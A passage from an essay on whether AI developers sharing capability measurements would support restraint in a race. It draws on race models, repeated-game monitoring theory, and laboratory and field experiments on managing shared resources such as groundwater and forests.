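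This remedy is worse than it seems for AI developers because retaliation would add to the danger that the agreement exists to limit. A cartel can raise its price again after a price war, but developers that raced for two months over a false alarm would keep the capabilities they had gained. Fines or loss of access to chips would not have this drawback, but rivals cannot impose them just by watching each other.

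The measures that developers have proposed are also likely to produce false alarms. A company that began splitting text into more tokens could appear to break a limit on loss without training a stronger model.

Pooled figures are a poor basis for enforcing an agreement among three or more developers, however well they track the shared risk, because they don't show who cheated. Suppose three developers each agree to gain no more than 4 points a quarter on a capability index, and a trade body publishes only their combined gain, which is 15 instead of the agreed maximum of 12. Each honest developer knows that one of the other two has cheated, but not which, so it can only punish both or neither. If there were only two developers, each could work out the other's gain by subtracting its own from the total.

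Faster reporting can also make cooperation harder. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, proved that when partners observe each other perfectly, shortening the reporting lag has the same effect as making them more patient. When observation is noisy and the partners are already patient, shortening the lag reduces the scope for cooperation. Roughly, a report covering a longer period lets partners average out some of the noise and punish only on strong evidence. A single threat can then deter cheating throughout the period. On this reasoning, a carefully audited quarterly figure could support an agreement better than an erratic weekly one.

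Irregular delays are less of an obstacle. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, showed that very patient players can still cooperate when they learn of each other's actions after random delays. The players do this by waiting to respond until late signals have had time to arrive. AI developers that fear losing a decisive race may not be patient enough to cooperate this way.

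### Why knowing more raises the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*

In a single race, no team gets the chance to retaliate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

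A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A large μ means differences in skill outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose in three settings, with complete safety as the maximum in each:

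- When no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ / (en).
- When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1).
- When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

If e is 1 in the last formula, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3 without risking being overtaken, because a runner-up that abandoned all precautions would then only draw level. A leader that is 0.05 ahead can maintain a level of only 0.05, however capable it is.

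Their formulas for the total risk of disaster give these results:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The two-team race with μ = 10 shows why public knowledge can be dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is below 2, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens 19 percent of the time. Even two highly capable teams then cut corners if they can see that they are close, though each would have been careful if it had known only its own capability.

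The race is safest when teams don't know their own capability, because a team with no idea of its chances gains little by skimping on safety but bears the full extra risk if it wins. In this model, developers never make the race safer by testing their own systems, and may make it more dangerous. Sharing the results increases the risk further in some cases and reduces it in others. With half the enmity and little difference in skill (the bottom row), sharing reduces the risk from 78 to 67 percent. With five teams and full enmity, it makes almost no difference.

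This is a serious warning about publishing league tables, but the model leaves out most of the purposes of shared measurement. The teams choose once, simultaneously, so they cannot make promises, check them or respond when one is broken. They also know the exact odds of disaster and learn only about skill, whereas test results may change an AI developer's view of the danger. Armstrong and colleagues caution in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

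### What changes when luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model, with two states as the rivals, but added luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

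Making capabilities public now has two opposing effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, since the laggard has little to gain by taking risks and the leader has room to be careful. States that find they are close cut back on safety, but much less so when a small advantage only slightly improves the chance of winning. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, which assumes fairly high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. That threshold depends on the other settings, and nobody has measured m for AI. They did confirm one of the earlier findings, that a race in which no state knows even its own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

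When a game-theory model also lets the loser of the race cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own care. This version describes AI better, since a company in second place can also release a dangerous AI system.

Cold War missiles illustrate the danger of hiding capabilities. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 more than a thousand. Verified figures might have prevented much of this buildup. But revealing capabilities can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in 1957, the Americans saw that a close rival was ahead and gave priority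 to their neglected satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects occur but not which is more common.

Decisiveness probably changes as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require, and the race became more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness in the early stages of a technology and consider private knowledge safer near the end of the race.

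### Revealing position and revealing compliance

The two bodies of theory conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different information. *Racing to the Precipice* is only about position, meaning how capable a developer's models are compared with a rival's, since its teams have no limit to comply with. In the repeated game, players only need to know about compliance, meaning whether a rival has kept within a limit. They can punish a defection without knowing who is ahead.

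Developers could show that they are keeping an agreement without revealing much about their progress. Suppose they agreed not to train a model to a loss below 0.70 on a shared secret text. If two companies published figures of 0.71 and 0.78, everyone would know which was closer to the limit, and the one at 0.78 might hurry to catch up. If an auditor certified only that both were above 0.70, each company would learn little except that the other had kept the agreement. But outsiders would also learn less about how near the danger was.

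OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published information about how far along they are, but there is no agreed limit to judge it against. Their curves don't show which company is ahead, but a steep curve could still alarm a competitor.

Knowing each other's position can still help companies that want a deal. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can tell from its rival's capability whether the rival is complying, because both know the path they are supposed to follow. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range, so they need some idea of its size.

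News of compliance can also backfire, though under narrower conditions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good, with the rival finding out after a random delay. If the delay is long, racing until disaster can be self-enforcing. If it is short, and each firm knows that the other is rational, both eventually stop. But suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the sort that would ever stop. In the paper's numerical example, the firms can still stop together at an agreed moment if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6, news travels fast enough that a firm is willing to stop first.

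In this example, better monitoring thus does harm before it does good, but only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is below about 12 percent. A developer that would rush whatever the others did, like the one Carlsmith describes, could produce such distrust.

Whether sharing helps therefore depends heavily on how many rounds the developers expect to play. AI companies train one model after another, so they can repeatedly observe and respond to each other. If they knew that a particular model would settle the race, each would have reason to defect on that one. Restraint in the round before would then go unrewarded, giving them reason to defect there too, and the agreement could unravel from the end. If they don't know which model will be decisive, the unraveling has no known last round to start from. The chance that any given model will end the race still lowers d,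 which makes restraint harder to sustain but does not rule it out.

Whether shared measurements lead to restraint also depends on what developers stand to lose from a disaster, since measurements alone cannot make them care enough about avoiding one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks) even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

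The arguments for and against sharing both suggest that it helps more when done early. While a decisive lead still seems distant, developers value future cooperation more, can tolerate slower detection of defections, and gain less by cutting corners against a close rival. When a decisive lead seems near, they need to learn of defections almost immediately, and each published advance gives a rival more reason to hurry. Developers that wait until the danger is obvious before sharing their progress may therefore start when sharing helps least.

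## Laboratory experiments on information and shared resources

Game theorists assume that players work out their best strategy and expect their rivals to do the same. To see what people actually do, researchers have paid volunteers to share a resource in a laboratory and varied what the volunteers knew about it and about one another.

### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow a design from Indiana University. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) used it to compare groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another and groups that could do both.

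Eight students sit at computers. In each round, each student divides some tokens between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents a token, and a common pool. The pool pays everyone the same amount per token, but that amount falls as the group invests more. If the group puts in X tokens altogether, each token in the pool pays

23 − 0.25X cents

The group earns most with 36 tokens in the pool. Each token in the pool then returns 14 cents, and a player with 10 tokens a round earns about 91 cents on average. But a player who puts in all 10 while the others keep to their share earns about 126 cents. If all players try to maximize their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and earns only 66 cents.

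Efficiency is the group's gain from the pool above the safe return, as a share of the largest possible gain. The gain is largest with 36 tokens in the pool, when each token earns 9 cents more than the safe return, for a total of 324 cents. With 64 tokens, each earns 2 cents more, for a total of 128 cents, so efficiency is 40 percent. Beyond 72 tokens, the pool pays less than the safe investment, and efficiency is negative.

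The researchers ran the game with 10 tokens per player and with 25, but used only the larger number when they allowed fines:

| What players could do besides investing | Efficiency with 10 tokens each | Efficiency with 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | – | 39%, but the cost of fining wiped out the gain |
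| Talk once, then fine one another | – | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | – | 93%, or 90% after fines |

Talking helped the players cooperate, although nobody could enforce a promise. They left their computers, sat facing one another and agreed how much each would invest, then went back and chose in private. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, which in theory is a poor basis for enforcement. Even so, players in the 10-token games broke their promises on only 19 of 368 occasions. When the total came out too high, the others scolded the unknown culprit ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and the culprit usually went back to the agreed amount.

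Players found it harder to keep agreements when they had 25 tokens each instead of 10, and the rate of broken promises rose from 5 to 13 percent. One reason may be how much harm a single player could do. If seven players keep to the best plan and the eighth invests everything, efficiency falls to 98 percent in the 10-token game but to 68 percent in the 25-token game. A leading AI developer is more like a player with 25 tokens, because it could undo an agreement by itself. Mestelman (2014) notes that most later experiments used the smaller endowment, so the literature may overstate what talking can achieve.

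The players who could fine but not talk had better information, since they saw what each person had invested. They could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but some players who had been fined took revenge on light users, whom they suspected of fining them. Accurate figures on each player and a means of punishment therefore produced no net benefit, but a single discussion beforehand made a large difference.

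The best results came from groups that designed their own penalties. Of six experienced groups that had the chance, four agreed on a limit and a scale of fines, and their members broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time. These groups reached 90 percent efficiency after fines, which Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes as the highest return in any of these laboratory experiments. The two groups that did not agree on fines reached 56 percent efficiency, and their members defected 42 percent of the time. The penalties may not explain all of this difference, because groups already inclined to cooperate were probably more likely to agree on a system.

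In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Ostrom and others had more than 400 students harvest tokens from a grid on a screen, to model a fishery or forest more realistically than a formula does. The tokens grew back faster where neighbouring tokens remained, so players had to decide where and when to harvest as well as how much. Fines again did not improve the harvest unless the players could also communicate. Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that conventional economic theory predicts no effect from unenforceable promises or costly fines, yet researchers have found effects from both in a variety of social dilemmas.

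Two AI companies that publish curves of their models' dangerous capabilities on their websites are so far more like the players who saw one another's numbers without talking. If the laboratory results carry over, the companies would gain more from meeting to agree on limits than from refining their measurements.

### Copying the highest earner

Information about individuals can do harm when players cannot discuss it. In *Subject-specific Performance Information can worsen the Tragedy of the Commons*, Villena and Zecchetto (2011) put 48 business and economics students in Chile into six groups of eight. Each player had 30 tokens, and the groups played 20 rounds without talking. In three groups, players saw their own earnings and the group's total investment. In the other three, they also saw what every other player had invested and earned.

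In this version, the group does best with 72 tokens in the pool. If members each act selfishly, the total reaches 128, and at 144 the pool is no better than the safe investment. The groups that saw only totals ended up close to 128. The groups that saw individual results averaged about 136, halfway between 128 and 144. Going from 128 to 136 cuts efficiency from about 40 percent to 21 percent.

Villena and Zecchetto's explanation is that people copy whoever is earning most. Every token in the pool earns the same, so while the pool pays more than the safe investment, the player with the most tokens in it earns the most. Suppose the pool holds 128 tokens and each earns 16 units more than a safe one, a margin that shrinks by one unit for every token added. A player with 20 tokens in the pool gains 320 extra units, and a player with 16 gains 256. If the second player copies the first, the total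 rises to 132 tokens, the margin falls to 12, and each gains 240, which is less than the second player gained before copying.

Players who saw individual results could instead have copied whoever set the best example for the group, but if anything they showed less restraint. About 5 percent of their choices were at or below a player's fair share of the total that was best for the group, compared with about 11 percent when players saw only group figures.

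This evidence is only suggestive. Each condition had three groups, so Villena and Zecchetto had to treat rounds as observations to get statistical significance. The groups' average investments overlapped between conditions over the full 20 rounds, though not over the last 10. Players also copied the average more than the highest earner. But cooperation also declined in another common-pool experiment when players' conduct was public, apparently for a different reason. Players who had taken less than average reacted badly to seeing individual earnings, and the heavy users did not cut back enough to make up for it.

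Investors and rivals already hear a lot about what AI companies earn. Publishing internal measurements would also show how hard each company is pushing to earn it, which is what an imitator needs to know. An auditor's certificate that a company has stayed within a limit would give rivals much less to copy.

### A known threshold and an unknown one

In the pool game, each token of overuse does a little more damage. Other resources hold up under pressure until they reach a threshold and then collapse, as a fish stock may do below a critical size. The economist Scott Barrett argued, in work on climate treaties, that a known threshold of this kind can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which "nature herself enforces an agreement". If crossing the threshold would be bad enough, and the other countries are doing only their share of what is needed to avoid it, each country wants to do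 its own share, because a single shirker would bring the catastrophe on everyone, including itself.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, in groups of 10. Each player could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each, and contribute them to a joint project. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the 10 players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding, and then contributed once.

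If everyone contributes 15 chips, each player ends up with €12.50, not counting a separate €20 for taking part. If one player gives only 10 while the others give 15, the group's total is 145 chips. That player saves €5 on chips but loses the €15 and a little of the project's payment, ending up with €2.25 instead of €12.50.

Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. The players therefore face the dilemma again, because all 10 would be better off if everyone bought all their chips, but no player has a selfish reason to buy an expensive one.

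The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had contributed far less than promised. None of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold avoided disaster. Sixteen of them had contributed too little to have any chance, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance. Uncertainty about the damage made no such difference. For half of the groups in each condition, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all 10 groups that knew the threshold but not the loss avoided disaster.

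The next question was how much uncertainty is too much. If the possible thresholds cover a range of width W, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/W. With L for the loss, c for the cost of an expensive chip and b for the payment it brings its buyer, a selfish player will do a fair share, provided the others do, only if

W ≤ L / (c − b)

In this game, the right-hand side is 15 / 0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of that line. They ran three new versions, with 10 groups of 10 players each, and compared them with two from the earlier experiment:

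| Threshold, in chips | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 certain to; 6 with a 30 to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 18% | 1 with a 7% chance; 9 with none |

Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 made cooperation collapse. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, the most generous group contributed 139 chips, one fewer than needed to start reducing the risk. Players still made ambitious pledges when the range was wide, but mainly to encourage others to contribute, and they often broke those pledges.

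People contribute more when they believe there is a threshold to avoid, even if they are uncertain where it is. Groups do particularly badly when they don't know even the odds of different thresholds, and AI developers have no agreed odds either. In an experiment where the odds were unknown, groups did better if their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

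### Whether capability metrics could be precise enough

Groups could cope with a range of 145 to 155, about 3 percent either side of the middle. That percentage is specific to the game, because it depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of restraint. But it suggests judging a metric by whether it can narrow the range of possible danger points enough that each developer benefits from stopping short of all of them.

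Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 marks where he expects new abilities, not where disaster becomes likely, so its narrowness is less promising than it looks. The danger point on that scale would also move as reinforcement learning improved.

METR's time horizon is more closely related to the danger that AI will take over AI research. Even if experts agreed that this would happen at a horizon between 50 and 400 hours, that range would cover three doublings, or about 11 months of progress at METR's latest rate. A developer that stopped at 50 hours would give up most of a year's advances to avoid a danger that might not begin until 400 hours.

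Uncertainty about how capable today's models are, as in the wide intervals around Epoch AI's scores, adds to the problem. Barrett and Dannenberg see similar limits in early-warning signals for the climate, which may fail completely, raise false alarms or arrive too late to act on.

There may also be no threshold. If the risk rises steadily with capability, a better metric would show how fast it rises, but developers would still face the same dilemma.

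Being convinced that the disaster would be very large could make up for some of this vagueness. If the loss in the game had been €150 instead of €15, the right-hand side of the formula would have been 158 chips, and even a threshold between 100 and 200 would have left selfish players with a reason to do their share. This is only a prediction, because Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large. It is also more hopeful for people than for companies. An executive may fear for her own life and her children's, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does to everyone else. Evidence about how bad a disaster would be may therefore be as useful as evidence about when it would come, provided that the people who decide consider what they themselves would lose.

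Developers could avoid the uncertainty by picking a number, as Pachocki proposes. They would then know exactly where the limit was, but crossing it would not necessarily cause a disaster. A company that trained a model to 0.69 under a limit of 0.70 would probably cause no disaster and would have a better model to sell. When the real threshold is uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend imposing penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

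### From students to companies

In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule and keep the rest the same. If restraint increases when they let players talk, they can be fairly confident that talking was the cause. This is very hard to establish in an industry where many things change at once. The small size of the groups is not much of a weakness here, since only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI.

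The small stakes are a more serious limitation. A player who broke an agreement in the 10-token game gained about 35 cents a round, which may not be worth being insulted for, whereas a developer could gain billions of dollars. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions encourage restraint than about how much restraint those conditions would produce in companies.

The pool games also ended within about two hours, and no player could use gains from one round to escape the others in the next, as a developer that automates its research might. In the threshold games, players made only one decision for money, so those results don't show whether people would learn to hold back if they watched a danger approach for years and could measure it better each year.

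The players were also identical, which made a fair share easy to find (150 chips among 10 people is 15 each). Developers differ in money, computing power and position, and a company that is behind may not think it fair to stop where it is. Developers also answer to investors, who may not care about a rival's criticism. But developers can sign contracts, hire auditors and build reputations that last for decades, which the students could not do.

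In all these experiments a computer recorded every choice, so nobody could falsify a result. Developers that measure their own models would first have to convince one another that their results were accurate.

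## Field experiments on community monitoring and groundwater use

Villagers who share a well or a forest have more at stake than students in experiments with tokens, and someone has to measure what they take because no computer records it. To test whether monitoring is worth the effort, researchers have randomly chosen which communities get help with it. Otherwise the results would be hard to interpret, because villages that start monitoring on their own may already cooperate well enough to look after the resource without it.

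### Six coordinated trials

The most direct test appeared in 2021, when Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, combined randomised trials from six countries. The trials followed a common plan and covered 400 communities that received help with monitoring and 347 that did not. Purohit sets out the details in a policy brief of the same title for EGAP, a research network:

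| Country | Shared resource | Main threat | Communities with / without monitoring | How researchers measured the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 / 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 / 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 / 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
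| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 / 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 / 37 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 / 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

In every country but China, the programme began with a community workshop. Local partner organisations then trained monitors and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year. Residents heard the findings at meetings or read them on flyers. In Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, the findings also went to a body that managed the resource.

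Besides data, the communities therefore had a meeting about the problem, a neighbour paid to do the monitoring and, in four countries, a report to someone in authority. If the whole package has a small effect, data alone probably has a smaller one.

Slough and colleagues found that community monitoring reduced resource use and raised users' knowledge and satisfaction, all by "modest amounts". According to Purohit, the reductions were largest where overuse was most severe.

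No single country's trial could have established this with much confidence. In a simple comparison of 80 communities with 80 others, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one community and the average). In a pooled comparison of 400 communities with 347, that figure falls to about 0.14. Adjusting for conditions before the trial can reduce it further, while real differences between countries increase it. However, researchers cannot convert the pooled result into litres or hectares, because a standard deviation of deforestation and one of electricity use measure different things.

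Monitoring also did not reliably make people feel more responsible for the resource. In Liberia, it improved people's answers to questions about norms against damaging the resource and willingness to help protect it, but in Peru it worsened them. The researchers attributed this to differences in the institutions already in place.

The Costa Rican trial is the closest of the six to the groundwater comparison. EGAP's *Community Monitoring to Facilitate Climate Change Adaptation By Local Institutions* explains that elected residents in rural Costa Rica run small water organisations that handle everything from billing to repairs. After a year of monitoring, the researchers detected modest reductions in pumping and modest improvements in water quality and users' satisfaction. One organisation in each community both received the reports and managed the supply, so it could act on bad news without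 first persuading a rival to do the same. AI developers have no such body above them, so each can respond to its own figures but cannot restrain the others.

Groundwater monitoring went much less well in Brazil than in the other five countries, where at least 80 percent of the communities monitored in every quarter of the year. In Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, far fewer did, and the number fell as the year went on, even though these communities were relying more and more on groundwater. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* attributes much of the failure to how hard it was to coordinate. Communities were less likely to monitor if their leaders, or residents in general, found it hard to organise anything together. Purohit adds that the water-level sensors did not work in every community and that the partner organisations had a weaker local presence. Monitoring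 is itself a collective task, so a group that can't organise restraint may also struggle to organise monitoring.

### Moving the damage out of sight

Villagers in Uganda did monitor their forest, but *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports that some of the forest use moved to unmonitored areas. A monitor who walked the usual route could have reported an improvement while the forest as a whole was no better off.

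One possible reason is that villagers feared punishment for what a monitor saw. If so, Eisenbarth suggested in an account from the University of Exeter, programmes could monitor more widely or keep people from predicting which parts of the forest would go unmonitored. The researchers thought lasting success depended on self-restraint, which might require new norms and rules, but a year of monitoring had not changed the norms.

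In another part of the Ugandan trial, Eisenbarth and colleagues tested text messages reminding villagers of the rules on forest use. The messages made recipients think sanctions for rule-breakers were more likely, but recipients did not fully comply with the rules or systematically use the forest less.

Kaplan fears that a loss limit would cause the same kind of displacement by pushing developers towards reinforcement learning. Eisenbarth's remedy would also apply to AI developers. An auditor could choose at short notice which models and training stages to inspect, so a developer could not know in advance where to hide work. The auditor would need access to the company, which a self-published curve doesn't give.

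### Games and water budgets in India

In the six countries, residents monitored the resource and heard about its condition. A programme in India went further and let farmers practise managing groundwater. *The Gendered Game* (Meinzen-Dick, Falk and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the game that the International Food Policy Research Institute and the Foundation for Ecological Security, an Indian organisation, designed for villages where wells were running low.

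Men and women play in separate groups, usually of five. Each round represents one growing season after the monsoon, when farmers depend most on groundwater. Each player chooses between a crop that needs a lot of water and pays well and one that needs less water but pays less. The facilitator hands out each player's earnings in private, adds up the water everyone has used, and marks the new level on a large banner showing a well with 50 units of water. The group plays up to 10 rounds in silence and then up to 10 in which players may talk.

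Afterwards the whole community meets to discuss the game, and a facilitator shows the real trend in local groundwater levels. The villagers then draw up a crop water budget, which compares the groundwater they expect to have with what their planned crops would need. Residents can run all of this after brief training, for 70 to 120 dollars per community.

*Effectiveness of games for experiential learning and collaborative governance of groundwater* (Falk, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2025) reported on the programme after it had reached 1,779 communities in five states. The evidence about the programme's effects comes from a randomised trial in 472 communities in Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka and Rajasthan. Two-thirds of these communities received the package.

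Communities that took part were significantly more likely to introduce or alter rules on water, and participants were more likely to say they had helped maintain shared water infrastructure. More women took part in deciding what their household would grow. Falk and colleagues had expected people to understand the aquifer better, then come to disapprove of overuse, and then change the rules. But they did not find the effect they expected on knowledge or norms, and they say they need to understand why the rules changed anyway.

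People may already know that the water is running out and lack only an occasion to act together. If so, a meeting where developers had to discuss their figures could encourage restraint even if they learned nothing new from the figures, much as talking helped the students in the pool games.

The evidence that the villages saved water is weak, because an effect found in one analysis did not appear in a later one. Falk and colleagues reported that participants who farmed in the dry season cultivated significantly smaller plots than people in the comparison communities. A year later, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues analysed men and women separately and found no direct effect on either the area cultivated or the water needs of the main crop. Splitting the sample makes a small effect harder to detect, so the two analyses don't flatly contradict each other.

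Meinzen-Dick and colleagues did find an indirect connection. Women who had played were 4 percentage points less likely to say that their husbands alone chose the crops. The main crop needed about five times as much water per hectare when the husband alone chose as when the woman alone chose. Such a large gap probably reflects differences between the households as well as who decides, and the researchers treat it as an association. Even if who decides caused the whole gap, a shift of 4 points would lower the typical water requirement by only about 6 percent.

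All of these outcomes are also indirect measures of groundwater use. Participants reported their own crops and land, and may have wanted to please the people who had introduced the game. Local helpers estimated how much water each crop required. The researchers did not use metered pumping or well levels to evaluate the programme, and a farmer who switches to a crop that needs less water can still overwater it.

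### Comparing farmers with their neighbours

*Can we nudge farmers into saving water?* (Chabé-Ferret et al., 2019) reports a French trial that used meters but no meetings. Farmers with smart meters received a weekly message about their own water use and that of their group. The messages had no detectable effect on average use, but the heaviest users cut back and the lightest users increased their use.

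Both reactions make sense if people treat the group's average as normal. Suppose the average is 2,000 cubic metres. A farmer who uses 3,000 learns that she uses more than is normal, and one who uses 1,000 learns that he has been holding back more than anyone expected of him. If each moves 200 cubic metres towards the average, their total use stays the same. The outcome was worse among Villena and Zecchetto's students, who drifted towards the highest earners when they saw individual results.

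Movement towards the middle would have different effects among AI developers. The state of an aquifer depends on total pumping, whereas the most dangerous AI model at any time is likely to belong to one of the leaders. If a leader slowed down while the laggards sped up, the immediate danger could fall, but more companies would be close together near the frontier, where Armstrong and colleagues expect them to cut corners on safety. AI companies also seem more likely to compare themselves with whoever is ahead than with the average.

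A message could instead compare each user's consumption with a target. A farmer who uses 1,000 cubic metres and learns that the sustainable share is 900 has no reason to use more, but the farmers would first have to agree on that share.

### Paying farmers to pump less

In Gujarat, India, the government subsidises the electricity farmers use to pump groundwater, so they save little by pumping less. The economists Nick Hagerty and Ariel Zucker tested paying farmers to pump less. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the results for 1,111 farmers in *Price Incentives for Groundwater Conservation in India*.

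Every farmer had a meter on his pump that recorded its running hours. After a month of readings, the researchers set a monthly benchmark for each farmer in the payment groups, at either 85 or 115 percent of the hours they expected him to pump. They offered him 50 or 100 rupees (0.60 or 1.20 dollars) for each hour he stayed below it. A farmer who went over the benchmark received no payment but could keep pumping. The 549 farmers in the comparison group received 100 rupees just for keeping the meter.

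Over three months, farmers who received the offer pumped 10.4 fewer hours a month than the comparison group, or 22 percent less. Their electricity use fell by 140 kilowatt-hours a month, or 23 percent, and their yields did not change. The programme cost 6.10 rupees for each kilowatt-hour saved, or about 850 rupees (10 dollars) per farmer a month. Buying the same electricity would have cost 5.40 rupees per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity savings nearly covered the programme's cost, before counting the value of the water.

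Because the comparison farmers also had meters, the 22 percent reduction in pumping is the effect of adding the payment offer to metering. The trial had no farmers without meters, so it can't show what metering achieves alone, but metered farmers were evidently still pumping a lot of water that they would give up for a small payment.

The benchmark set at 85 percent of expected pumping saved more than the one set at 115 percent and cost less than half as much per unit. Under the 115 percent benchmark, a farmer expected to pump for 50 hours could collect up to 750 rupees without changing his usual pumping, because his benchmark was 57.5 hours. Under the 85 percent benchmark, or 42.5 hours, he earned nothing until he had cut back by 7.5 hours. Anyone who rewards AI developers for staying under a capability limit would face the same problem, because a company could be paid without changing its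 plans if the limit were set above what it was going to do anyway.

The first 50 rupees of payment reduced hours of pumping more than the next 50 did. The higher payment made more difference to electricity use, which suggests that farmers with powerful pumps wanted more money before they would switch them off, probably because an hour of pumping was worth more to them.

An earlier scheme in Punjab, in northern India, gave farmers who enrolled a monthly allowance of electricity and paid them for what they left unused. In *Can cash incentives modify groundwater pumping behaviors?*, Mitra, Balasubramanya and Brouwer (2023) estimate that the scheme reduced electricity use and irrigation hours by 7.5 to 30 percent, with no loss of rice. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's. Farmers chose whether to enrol, and Mitra and colleagues had to correct for that statistically. The scheme also gave enrolled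 farmers eight hours of uninterrupted daytime power instead of a mixture of day and night supply. Farmers whose power comes on at night may leave the pump running, so the better hours could have saved some of the water without any cash.

Yields held up in both places, which makes the payments look like a bargain but also limits the comparison with AI. The farmers gave up water that was adding little to their harvest, so ten dollars a month does not indicate what it would cost to hold back a finished model during its most profitable months.

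### How much to expect from measurement alone

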